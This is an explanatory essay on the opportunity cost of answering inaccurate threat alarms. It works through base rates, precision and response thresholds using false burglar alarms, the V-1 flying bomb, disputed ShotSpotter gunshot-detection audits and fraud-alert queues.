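# The opportunity cost of responding to inaccurate threat detection

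## What a response to a doubtful threat costs

Police forces, air defences and computer security teams depend on warnings that are often wrong. The opportunity cost of responding to inaccurate threat detection is the value of the other work that people and equipment could have done in the time spent on the response. It is separate from the cost of wages and fuel, and from the harm that follows when a defender ignores a warning that turns out to be true.

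In 2002, police in the United States responded to about 36 million alarm activations, most of them from burglar alarms, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, according to *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police departments from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Between 94 and 98 percent of alarm calls were false, and each false call took about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. Cities that try to recover the money generally don't count what the guide calls "lost-opportunity costs", such as the hours officers could have spent on crime hot spots. Other emergency callers also wait longer while officers respond to false alarms.

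### Opportunity cost

Opportunity cost is a term from economics. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, defines it as the value of the next best use of a good or service. Henderson's encyclopedia entry, *Opportunity Cost*, gives the example of someone who goes to a movie and would otherwise have stayed at home with a book. The cost of the movie is the ticket price plus the pleasure of reading the book. Only the best alternative counts. It would be a mistake to add the value of others, such as swimming or cleaning the kitchen, because the moviegoer could not have done them all in the same two hours.

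Where a market exists, opportunity cost can be estimated largely from prices. For a power station, the Treasury tells officials to start from the market price of the land and the wages of the engineers. It similarly tells them to value labour by counting pay, pensions and the other costs of employing someone. That is reasonable when a manager can hire more staff at the going rate, but it is a poor guide for a night shift with ten officers and no way of getting an eleventh. An hour of an officer's time on that shift may be worth far more than the wage, or almost nothing if nothing else is happening.

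An hour spent responding to a threat has an opportunity cost even if the city has already paid for it. *The Green Book* tells officials to ignore sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, but to count the opportunity cost of continuing to use what the money bought. For example, a patrol car bought last year doesn't have to be paid for again, but sending it to one street still keeps it away from another.

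There is some evidence that people overlook opportunity costs unless reminded of them. *Opportunity cost neglect*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 14,005 participants, found a consistent but modest effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, considerably smaller than the first study of the subject had estimated in 2009. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every commander or police chief who answers doubtful alarms has forgotten what else the staff could do.

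**Gross commitment** is everything a defender spends on a threat, whether or not those resources had another use. A department that sends two officers to an alarm for half an hour each has a gross commitment of one officer-hour. **Net diversion** is the part of the gross commitment that would otherwise have done useful work elsewhere. If one of the two officers would otherwise have been idle, the net diversion is half an officer-hour.

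### How often a detector is right

An "accurate" alarm can mean several things, and an alarm can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Suppose a sensor examines 1,000 noises in a day, 5 of which come from real break-ins. It raises an alarm for 4 of those 5 and for 36 of the 995 harmless noises.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common real threats are among all the events a detector examines | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5% |
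| Sensitivity | The share of real threats that set off an alarm | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless events that set off an alarm | 36 of 995, or about 3.6% |
| Precision | The share of alarms that are real threats | 4 of 40, or 10% |

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This sensor has a false-positive rate below 4 percent, meaning it goes off for fewer than 4 in 100 harmless noises. Its precision is only 10 percent, meaning 9 of its 10 alarms are false, because harmless noises outnumber break-ins by about 200 to 1. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as 96 percent accurate, since it sorts 963 of the 1,000 noises correctly, but a device that never sounded an alarm would be 99.5 percent accurate.

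Medical statisticians call precision the positive predictive value, and instead of the false-positive rate they usually report specificity, the share of harmless cases that a test correctly leaves alone (here about 96.4 percent). *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are generally treated as stable features of a given test, while the predictive value changes with how common the condition is. If the same sensor were moved to a district where 50 in every 1,000 noises are break-ins, its precision would rise from 10 percent to a little over half. Setting the sensor to detect more of the real break-ins will usually make it flag more slammed doors as well.

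### False alarms and weapons that miss

All of this concerns doubt about whether a threat exists. A defender may instead face a threat that certainly exists but seldom hits its target. Both problems are called inaccuracy, but they need separate treatment.

The V-1, the German flying bomb of 1944 and 1945, is a well-documented example of a weapon that missed. Evans and Delaney (2018), in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, used British wartime records to map where the missiles fell. Germany launched 10,386 of them against Britain. Many failed early, British defences destroyed 3,986 in flight, and 2,420, or 23 percent of the total, hit London. Of the missiles that reached the city, half came down within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge, which Evans and Delaney took as the aiming point in the absence of a firm record. Engineers call this radius the circular error probable, and 12.5 km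 is very poor by the standard of later missiles. (Engineers also speak of a weapon's precision, by which they mean how tightly its shots cluster. That has nothing to do with the precision of an alarm.)

But a weapon's inaccuracy matters less when its target is large, and London was enormous. Its civil defence region had the area of a circle 24.4 km in radius, so a V-1 could miss Tower Bridge by ten kilometres and still land on a London street. Forty percent of the hits fell on the inner county, which made up 16 percent of the area and held 38 percent of the people. The V-1 and the V-2 rocket together caused 26 percent of London's deaths from air attack in the war. The V-1 would have been close to useless against a small target, because with that scatter only about one in a thousand of the missiles that reached London would have landed within 500 metres of a particular factory.

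The two kinds of inaccuracy enter the same sum at different places:

expected harm = chance that the threat is real × chance that it hits × harm if it hits

If a weapon never misses but the warning of it is right one time in ten, the expected harm is the same as when the warning is certain and the weapon hits one time in ten. The remedies differ because a second sensor or a telephone call can show that an alarm is false before anyone leaves the station, but no check can show that a real missile already in the air will miss.

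False alarms and inaccurate weapons can both draw a response larger than the harm they would do. With false alarms, this happens because there are so many of them. Responding to each one takes few resources, and nobody decides how much to spend in total. Fear and politics can drive an outsized response to an inaccurate weapon. A history published by the U.S. Department of Defense recounts that some on the Allied side believed the V-weapons were a hoax to draw bombers away from Germany. The campaign against them still became a top priority, for reasons of morale and politics as well as strategy.

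### Ten officers and forty alarms

In a small example, ten officers work an eight-hour shift, which gives their sergeant 80 officer-hours. The sensor described above sends 40 alarms during the shift, 4 of them real, and each takes one officer-hour to answer. The gross commitment is 40 officer-hours, half of the total.

The opportunity cost of responding to the sensor includes all 40 hours spent on its alarms, not just the 36 spent on false ones at an hour each. An officer at a real break-in is as unavailable to the rest of the district as an officer at a false alarm, so the 4 hours spent on real alarms displace other work too. Those 4 hours may do a great deal of good, which should be counted as a benefit of responding. Leaving them out of the opportunity cost as well would count that benefit twice.

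The figure of 36 can also be too high. The opportunity cost of answering the alarms is the value of the best other use of those 40 hours, so it depends on how much other useful work the officers had during the shift. On a quiet night, they may have had none.

| Other useful work available | Done if there were no alarms | Done alongside 40 alarms | Net diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours | 0 hours |
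| 60 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 80 hours or more | 80 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |

The gross commitment is 40 hours in every row, but the net diversion ranges from 0 to 40 hours. The sensor's precision is 10 percent in every row, so it is not the cause of this variation.

The opportunity cost of answering alarms depends on the value of the work they displace. If alarms take up 20 hours and the sergeant is free to choose what to drop, the least important 20 hours of work will go. Officers would perhaps skip a routine patrol past the shops but continue searching for a missing child. The cost is then lower than the average value of 20 hours of police work. On real shifts, however, alarms bunch together on the same stormy night, and a serious call comes in while officers are out on one. The work displaced is then whatever arrived at that moment, even if it was important. A shift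 with 20 spare hours in total can still have no officer free at eleven o'clock. For the same reason, an officer who seems idle may be useful because they are free to leave at once. Using that officer's time has no opportunity cost only if this readiness had no value either.

Published figures rarely measure the net diversion. Atherton, California, recorded 2,107 false residential alarms over 23 months. The town's *False Alarm Responses* (2018) allows at least two officers and half an hour each per alarm, for a total of 2,107 patrol hours. That is about 13 months of one full-time officer's work, at a cost of more than $136,000. These figures show the gross commitment, and only for false alarms. Unless the town would otherwise have employed fewer officers, it would have paid the $136,000 anyway. Staff described the volume of alarms as very disruptive to dispatch and field operations, which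 suggests that officers would have used much of the time for other work, but the hours alone cannot show what that work would have been.

False alarms may also take police time away from people who don't own alarms. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the households most at risk of burglary in the United States are poor, while alarms are more common in affluent areas. A department that assigns officers by call volume can end up sending them to areas with more alarms and away from areas with more burglaries.

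### When a poor alarm is still worth answering

It can still make sense to respond to an alarm that is usually wrong. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, while being caught does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 percent. An animal that sensibly runs at that threshold will therefore run unnecessarily 99 times in 100. Nesse uses the argument to explain why pain, fever and panic so often seem excessive. It also applies to any other response whose burden is small compared with the harm it prevents.

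The same arithmetic applies to the ten officers, whose alarms are 90 percent false on all three shifts. On the full shift, answering 40 alarms displaces 40 hours of other work and reaches 4 real break-ins, so responding is worthwhile if reaching each break-in does more good than ten hours of the displaced work. On the shift with 60 hours of other work, the figure falls to five hours. On the quiet shift, responding is worthwhile if it does any good at all.

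Nesse's result also depends heavily on his assumption that the response protects completely. If running saved the animal only half the time, the chance of a lion would have to be above 2 percent before running was worthwhile, and some responses protect much less than that. Australian police and insurers have reported that most burglaries are over within five minutes, and one study cited by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing found that police were more likely to catch burglars in the act at premises without alarms, where an eyewitness typically made the call. Alarms seem to deter burglars, but a sticker in the window may deter them too, and neither fact shows that sending two officers adds much. The case against answering every burglar alarm rests both on how rarely the alarm is true and on how little the visit achieves when it is. By the same reasoning, a detector that is nearly always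 right can waste a defender's time if the threats it finds are trivial and the staff had something better to do.

A defender has to estimate how often an alarm is right, decide which alarms to answer, and allow for opponents who raise false ones on purpose. The defender needs to do this before measuring what a response took away from other work, as when bombers were sent against V-weapons or police were sent to gunshot-sensor alerts in Chicago, and before trying to reduce that loss. The same reasoning can then be applied to AI-generated security reports and to dividing AI safety effort among uncertain threats.

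## Estimating how often an alarm is right

Getting from a detector's advertised accuracy to its precision requires the base rate, which the advertisement usually leaves out.

### From accuracy to precision

Suppose a city's sensors pick up 10,000 loud bangs, of which 1 percent are gunshots. The maker advertises 95 percent accuracy, meaning a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Of the 100 gunshots, 95 set off an alarm. The system also raises false alarms for 495, or 5 percent, of the 9,900 fireworks, backfiring engines and other harmless bangs. The police receive 590 alarms, of which 95 are real, so the precision is 95/590, or 16 percent.

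The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, the theorem that connects the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. There are two ways to work out what share of all bangs are gunshots that set off an alarm. One is to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity. The other is to multiply the share of all bangs that set off an alarm by the precision. Both must give the same answer, so:

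precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The denominator adds true and false alarms. In the example, the formula gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), which is again 16 percent. Changing one input at a time shows how much each one affects the result.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
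| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

Precision matches the advertised 95 percent only where half of all bangs are gunshots. Sensitivity matters least here because it is already close to 100 percent. Raising it to 100 percent would catch five more gunshots and increase precision by less than one percentage point. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent triples precision. The base rate has just as strong an effect and varies far more. One neighbourhood may have many times the gunfire of another, and the share of bangs that are gunshots falls sharply on a night of fireworks. The maker can't supply the base rate because it depends on where and when the buyer uses the device.

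People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for software that searches computer records for signs of a break-in.

The paper's example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, give a base rate of 20 in a million. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave a third of its alarms false. A rate of 1 in 1,000, though low, would produce about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones, for a precision of 2 percent. Sensitivity again makes little difference. If the software caught only 70 percent of intrusions, precision at the lower false-positive rate would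 fall from about 66 percent to 58 percent.

Axelsson concluded that the rate of false alarms sets the limit on what such software can do. In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) quotes the resulting advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions you expect to detect, rather than against all the harmless events that could have set one off. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers write more log entries and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

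The base rate in that calculation was an assumption, because figures on real intrusions were hard to get. A defender whose detector is already running can instead review past alarms and count how many were real. Police departments have tried this with gunshot sensors for years, and they and their critics still disagree about the answer.

### The dispute over ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter, sold by the American company SoundThinking, is a network of outdoor acoustic sensors that pick up possible gunfire. Software filters out sounds that clearly aren't gunshots and calculates where the others came from. An employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

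SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97 percent accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The company commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which put accuracy in 2022 at 97.63 percent, counting false alerts, missed shots and wrong locations as errors. False alerts came to 0.36 percent, apparently as a share of the alerts sent to police and not of all the harmless noises the sensors picked up. If so, the figure describes precision, which would be above 99 percent.

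City officials who reviewed police records reached very different figures. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) covered eight months of alerts from 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of them as shootings, depending on the month.

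Both sets of figures can describe the same system, because Edgeworth Economics counted the alerts shown to be wrong, while the city officials counted those shown to be right. Most alerts are never shown to be either. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and classified 47 as unfounded, meaning that something else, such as firecrackers, made the noise. The remaining 771, or 82 percent, were **unconfirmed alarms**, for which officers found no evidence either way. Counting only the alerts shown to be wrong as errors in effect treats all of these as correct, while using the confirmed share as the system's accuracy treats them all as false. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* draws the same distinction between the few alerts that are demonstrably wrong and the many that yield no evidence.

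Edgeworth Economics relied on SoundThinking's own error records. When a police department reports a possible mistake, the company reviews the incident and decides whether the system was wrong. An alert therefore counts as false only if officers realise it was false, their department reports it, and the company agrees. Officers who find an empty street have little to report, so false alerts can go uncounted.

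Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), an earlier edition of the audit, tested whether departments that seldom report errors had inflated the result. It left out the clients with the lowest reporting rates, and the accuracy for each year stayed above 96.6 percent. But because this test only compares departments with one another, it can't correct for false alerts that officers everywhere fail to recognise or don't bother to report. The New York police classified 5 percent of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, about 14 times the share that Edgeworth Economics found across all clients. One month in one city may be unusual, but a gap that large suggests that many known errors never reach the company's records.

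New York's contract used yet another measure. It required ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, and scored it as follows:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

This measure resembles sensitivity, except that it counts every alert as a detected shooting, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so a false alert raises the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78 percent. Another 165 alerts, all false, would have raised it to 90 percent. In the later statement *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the Comptroller's office called this an incentive to over-report. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to an activist group, rejects as "absolutely false"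 the general charge that the company has no contractual liability for false alerts.

SoundThinking (2024) argued in its reply to the New York audit that officers often find nothing after real gunfire. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay in the car. Some shooters pick up their casings because police can trace them. Wounded people leave if they can, witnesses refuse to talk, and officers who arrive at night often can't get footage from private cameras. The New York police added that an investigation may later confirm a shooting, but the department doesn't track how often this happens.

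SoundThinking is right that an alert can be correct even when a search finds nothing. The same reasoning weakens the 97 percent figure, because an alert can be false even when nobody complains. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which, it says, even an untrained listener can recognise gunshots. Because the company chose the recordings, they show at most that some unconfirmed alerts are real and can't be used to estimate how many.

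Chicago's 9.1 percent figure has further weaknesses. Police recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and leaving these out raises the share to 10.9 percent. They closed another 29,480 with a code for miscellaneous police service, which doesn't show whether anyone fired a shot. The inspector general also kept alerts tagged as duplicates, so one shooting may be counted more than once. Including illegal possession among the gun-related crimes, however, pushes the figure up, because officers responding to a firework may happen to find someone carrying a gun.

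If the sensors fail to detect a shot and nobody calls 911, there is normally no record of it. SoundThinking cites a New York police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shots-fired incidents go unreported to 911. If that is correct, 911 calls can't be used to identify most of the shots the sensors miss. Both the company's accuracy rate and the score in New York's contract leave out these unreported misses, which makes the system look more sensitive than it is.

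### Independent checks in Durham and Kansas City

Comparing sensor alerts with 911 calls partly avoids the problem, because evidence disappears after both. Cook and Soliman (2024) made this comparison in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, using a 12-month trial in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina.

| How police learned of the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed as shootings | Share confirmed |
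|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| Sensors and a 911 call | 214 | 96 | 45% |
| 911 call only | 408 | 113 | 28% |

Police confirmed 16 percent of all sensor alerts. They also failed to confirm two-thirds of the incidents that residents reported, so low confirmation rates are not unique to sensors. Still, they confirmed reports that came only from a 911 call about three times as often as reports that came only from the sensors. If real shots left evidence equally often in both groups, at most about 32 percent of the sensor-only alerts could have been real gunfire, even if all of the 911-only reports were. The assumption of equal evidence is probably too strong, because a caller may be a witness and people may be more likely to call when they see someone hurt. Cook and Soliman concluded that they could not estimate how many alerts were false.

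The Durham trial also provides rare data on the gunfire that ShotSpotter missed. The system produced alerts for only 26 of the 52 known incidents in which someone was shot, while residents called 911 about 50 of them. The sensors are not designed to detect gunfire indoors or in vehicles, which explains some of the misses. Eight misses were failures of the system. In three, an employee listened to a real gunshot and dismissed it. In four, the sensors produced no signal, and in one they gave the wrong location.

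The sensors detected 60 percent of all confirmed shootings, but that figure is inflated by 73 shootings that police knew about only through the sensors. Of the 209 confirmed shootings that residents reported, the sensors detected 96, or 46 percent. This is a better guide to sensitivity because residents' calls don't depend on the sensors, although both figures include shots that the system was never meant to pick up.

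A study in Kansas City, Missouri, found a smaller gap between sensors and callers. Reports from ShotSpotter sensors were 15 percent more likely than 911 calls to be classified as unfounded, according to a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the U.S. Justice Department's research arm. In both cities, sensor reports were classified as unfounded more often than residents' calls, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because departments use "unfounded" differently.

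*Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2023) found that Kansas City's sensors reported gunfire sooner and located it better than callers did. An alert can therefore be useful for its speed and location even if callers are more often right that a shot occurred. A reviewer pointed out that company analysts can edit some alert data, including the number of shots and their location. Kansas City analysts thought such edits were rare, but the researchers couldn't rule them out. Anyone planning to audit a detector should get a copy of each alert as it first arrived.

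### Narrowing the range

A defender can begin by setting limits on precision from existing records. The lower limit is the number of confirmed alarms divided by all alarms. The upper limit comes from subtracting the proven false alarms from the total and dividing what is left by the total. For New York in June 2023, these are:

lower limit = 122 / 940 = 13%

upper limit = (940 − 47) / 940 = 95%

These limits hold only if officers classified the alarms correctly. New York accepted a 911 call as confirmation, and callers can mistake fireworks for gunfire too, so the true lower limit may be somewhat below 13 percent. Chicago's records support a lower limit of roughly 9 percent but no useful upper limit, because its codes don't separate proven false alarms from unconfirmed ones.

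A range from 13 to 95 percent reflects the available evidence but is too wide for most decisions. The best way to narrow it is to investigate a random sample of the unconfirmed alarms much more thoroughly than usual. For gunshot alerts, investigators could return in daylight to search for casings, knock on doors and collect private video. Independent experts could also listen to the recordings, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks to measure the experts' own error rates. The sample must be random because alerts that the maker selects, or that residents complain about, aren't representative of the rest.

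Suppose investigators examine 100 of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts and find that 30 were gunfire and 50 were something else, but cannot resolve the other 20. Between 30 and 50 percent of the unconfirmed alerts, or about 231 to 386, would then be gunfire. Adding the 122 confirmed shootings gives a precision between 38 and 54 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Investigating 100 alerts would take a lot of work, but police would only need to do it occasionally.

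A second check is to fire blanks at times and places that the operators don't know in advance. The share of blanks that sets off an alarm is an estimate of sensitivity. Piza and colleagues mention field tests of this kind, which measured how accurately the sensors located the shots. To measure the false-positive rate, testers must also set off fireworks and other harmless bangs in roughly the mix that the city produces. They can then calculate precision from the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and a local base rate.

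Sources disagree over how much testing ShotSpotter has had. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely skipped validation tests and error-rate analysis. SoundThinking says it has published validation results. But on a web page titled *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?*, the company answers with the 0.5 percent figure from its commissioned audit, which is based on reports from police departments rather than on a test.

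Staged tests work poorly when the false-positive rate is very low. If testers set off 3,000 harmless bangs without a false alarm, they can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. They would need about 300,000 harmless events to show with the same confidence that Axelsson's software had reached 1 in 100,000. Testing that many events may be feasible with computer records, but not with fireworks. A random audit of real alarms is a more practical way to estimate precision for a detector that examines huge numbers of physical events.

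An audit of alarms can't reveal threats that didn't set off an alarm. ShotSpotter's employees dismiss most of the sounds they review, and auditors could check a random sample of those recordings for gunshots. But shots the sensors missed leave no recording. To estimate how many there are, a city needs staged shots or a source that doesn't depend on the sensors, such as hospital records of gunshot wounds.

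## Deciding which alarms deserve a response

Whether to answer an alarm that is right one time in ten depends on how much harm a response would prevent and on what the responders would otherwise be doing.

### The response threshold

Responding is worthwhile when:

probability of a real threat × harm prevented > cost of responding

Dividing both sides by the harm prevented gives the **response threshold**, the probability of a real threat above which answering an alarm does more good than the work it displaces:

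response threshold = cost of responding / harm prevented

Nesse's animal follows this rule when it runs from any noise that has more than a 1 percent chance of coming from a lion. A response that protects only partly prevents less harm, so the threat must be more likely to justify it.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe a version that Pauker and Kassirer developed for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above:

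1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. At the threshold probability of disease, p, the expected gain from treatment equals the expected loss, so p × B = (1 − p) × H.

The two formulas agree as long as B is the benefit after subtracting the cost of the response. If an alarm costs 3 units to answer and answering a real one lets police prevent 50 units of harm, B is 50 minus 3, or 47. H is 3, so the threshold is 3/50, or 6 percent. Forgetting to subtract the cost causes a larger error when responses are expensive. If answering cost 25 units, the threshold would be 50 percent, but using 50 for B would give 33 percent.

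*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) applies the same rule to cars that predict crashes. If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the car should sound a warning whenever the chance of a collision is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The paper also shows that if the estimate of that chance is never off by more than 5 percentage points, the average extra cost per decision is at most 5 percent of the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. In the earlier example, where those costs add up to 50 units, the limit is 2.5 units. The error adds no cost unless the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

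A wide estimate of precision, the share of alerts that are real, can be enough to decide whether to respond. New York's records put the precision of its gunshot alerts in June 2023 between about 13 and 95 percent. If police respond whenever precision is above 6 percent, they would answer the alerts at either end of that range, and auditing the unconfirmed ones would not change the decision. An audit might change it if the threshold were 16 percent, because the low end of the range is below that.

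Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn of a case in which the medical formula counts the same risk twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the new clot, which is the outcome treatment should prevent. The probability of the disease and the probability of the harm are then the same number, so the formula shouldn't include both. They instead treat the patient's underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of a new clot with the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. A defender facing an inaccurate weapon can make the same mistake by counting its misses in both the probability and the harm.

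### The shadow price of an hour

When a defender can't hire more staff at short notice, the main cost of responding is the staff's time. The **shadow price** of an hour is the value of the work lost when the defender uses up one more hour of a scarce resource. It gives the cost in the basic rule:

cost of responding = hours used × shadow price of an hour

Suppose an hour of routine patrol is worth one unit. An alarm has a 10 percent chance of being real, answering a real one prevents harm worth 50 units, and the visit takes an hour. Answering the alarm is therefore worth an average of 5 units per hour. An officer should answer it if the next waiting job is worth 3 units per hour, but not if that job is worth 8. The minimum probability that justifies a response is 6 percent in the first case and 16 percent in the second, even though the alarm and the sensor are the same.

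To find the shadow price, a sergeant can rank the waiting jobs by value per hour and assign hours in that order until none are left. Here is an invented list for the ten officers and their 80 hours.

| Work waiting | Hours needed | Value per hour | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Investigations with a suspect | 30 | 8 | 30 |
| Sensor alarms | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Follow-up visits to victims | 30 | 3 | 0 |
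| Routine patrol | 40 | 1 | 0 |

The officers answer 30 of the 40 alarms. If one of them went home an hour early, they would answer 29, so the shadow price is 5. If investigations needed only 10 hours, the officers could answer every alarm and spend 10 hours visiting victims, and the shadow price would fall to 3. If investigations needed 60 hours or more, the officers would answer no alarms, and the shadow price would be 8.

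Ranking alarms by value per hour can put an unlikely alarm ahead of a likelier one. Suppose two alarms each concern 50 units of harm. The first has a 10 percent chance of being real and takes an officer an hour to deal with, so responding yields an expected 5 units per hour. The second has only a 4 percent chance of being real but takes ten minutes. Responding to it yields an expected 2 units in a sixth of an hour, or 12 per hour, so it ranks higher.

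In practice, the sergeant doesn't know at six o'clock what will come in at nine, so the shadow price is a forecast. A reasonable starting point is the value of the least important work that officers managed to do on similar shifts. It should be higher if there might be nobody free to respond to an emergency later in the evening.

Liu, Di and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets*, use a similar comparison for computer servers. In their model, protecting a server pays when the following is greater than the cost of protection:

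accuracy of attack prediction × probability of attack × stakes

The stakes are the attacker's gain from success plus the attacker's loss from failure. The defender also has a limited total budget. If it runs out, the last unit has a shadow price, and servers on which spending would have been barely worthwhile get nothing.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, protecting every server worked best for the defender when there were fewer than 120 servers and worst when there were more than 312, even though that strategy was allowed to exceed the budget. Each added server costs about as much to protect as the last, but the average chance of attack on each server falls as servers are added, because the model has one attacker whose attack probabilities add up to one. These thresholds depend on the invented costs and rewards, and would be different for a real data centre.

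### Choosing a detector's setting

Many detectors let the user choose how strong a signal must be to set off an alarm. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more real threats. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every setting gives a trade-off curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Choosing a response threshold means choosing a point on this curve.

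The sensor in the ten-officer example caught 4 of 5 break-ins and raised 36 false alarms each day, or 40 of 50 break-ins and 360 false alarms over ten days. This is the loose setting in the table, shown alongside three invented alternatives for comparison. Each alarm takes an hour to answer, and answering a real one prevents 50 units of harm.

| Setting | Break-ins caught (of 50) | False alarms | Precision | Precision of the alarms added since the row above | Value per hour of answering the added alarms |
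|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 30 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 90 | 25% | 14% | 7.1 |
| Loose | 40 | 360 | 10% | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| Very loose | 45 | 855 | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |

If an hour is worth 3 units, the medium setting is best. Switching from medium to loose adds 280 alarms, only 10 of them real, and responding to these yields 1.8 units per hour. The loose setting's alarms yield 5 units per hour on average, with 10 percent of them real, but most of that value comes from alarms that the medium setting would also have raised. If an hour is worth 8 units, the strict setting is best, and if it is worth 1 unit, the loose one is.

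In general, the department should loosen the setting until the weakest alarms it lets through are only just above the response threshold. Average precision is the right guide only when the department can't change the setting and can't tell one alarm from another. It must then answer all 400 alarms or none, and at 3 units per hour it should answer them all.

*Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, gives a formula for comparing settings when the default is to take no action. For a response threshold t, the relative utility of a setting is:

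sensitivity − t/(1 − t) × (1 − base rate)/base rate × false-positive rate

The best setting is the one with the highest score. At a threshold of 6 percent, the medium setting scores 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the strict one and 0.34 for the loose one. The false-positive rate has a weight of almost 13 in this example because harmless noises outnumber break-ins by 199 to 1.

An alert threshold that was right in the morning can be wrong by evening if the shadow price has changed. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, recommends considering intensive-care beds and staffing when choosing the threshold. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, bases the threshold on how many patients the hospital wants to flag, because the usual comparison of benefits and harms leaves out whether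 enough staff are available.

Software can also change the alert threshold from minute to minute. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud alerts on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has reviewed it by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. One rule used fixed score thresholds to send suspicious transfers to analysts and block the most suspicious ones outright. Another had no automatic block, but raised the score needed for an alert as the queue grew.

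| | Fixed rule | Queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targeted money lost, six analysts | 12% | 22% |
| Share of targeted money lost, three analysts | 32% | 31% |
| Alerts that expired unreviewed, three analysts | 77% | 12% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule clearly kept losses lower, because its automatic blocks took up none of their time. With three, the difference in losses could have been due to chance. The queue-aware rule stopped more fraudulent payments before they went through, but the fixed rule intercepted more of the stolen money when the thieves tried to move it on. With four analysts, the queue-aware rule seemed to do better in the first ten runs, but ten new runs did not confirm this. Because the rules differ in two ways, the experiment can't isolate the benefit of watching the queue. Zeimarani and colleagues also didn't try to find the best version of either rule.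 Still, the results show that a fixed setting can lose its advantage when the team shrinks.

It might seem that sending a full team more alarms must reduce the number of real threats it finds. Phetmanee (2026), in *Constraint Migration*, proves that this depends on what happens to precision. In his model:

useful work = precision × the smaller of (alarms received, alarms the team can investigate)

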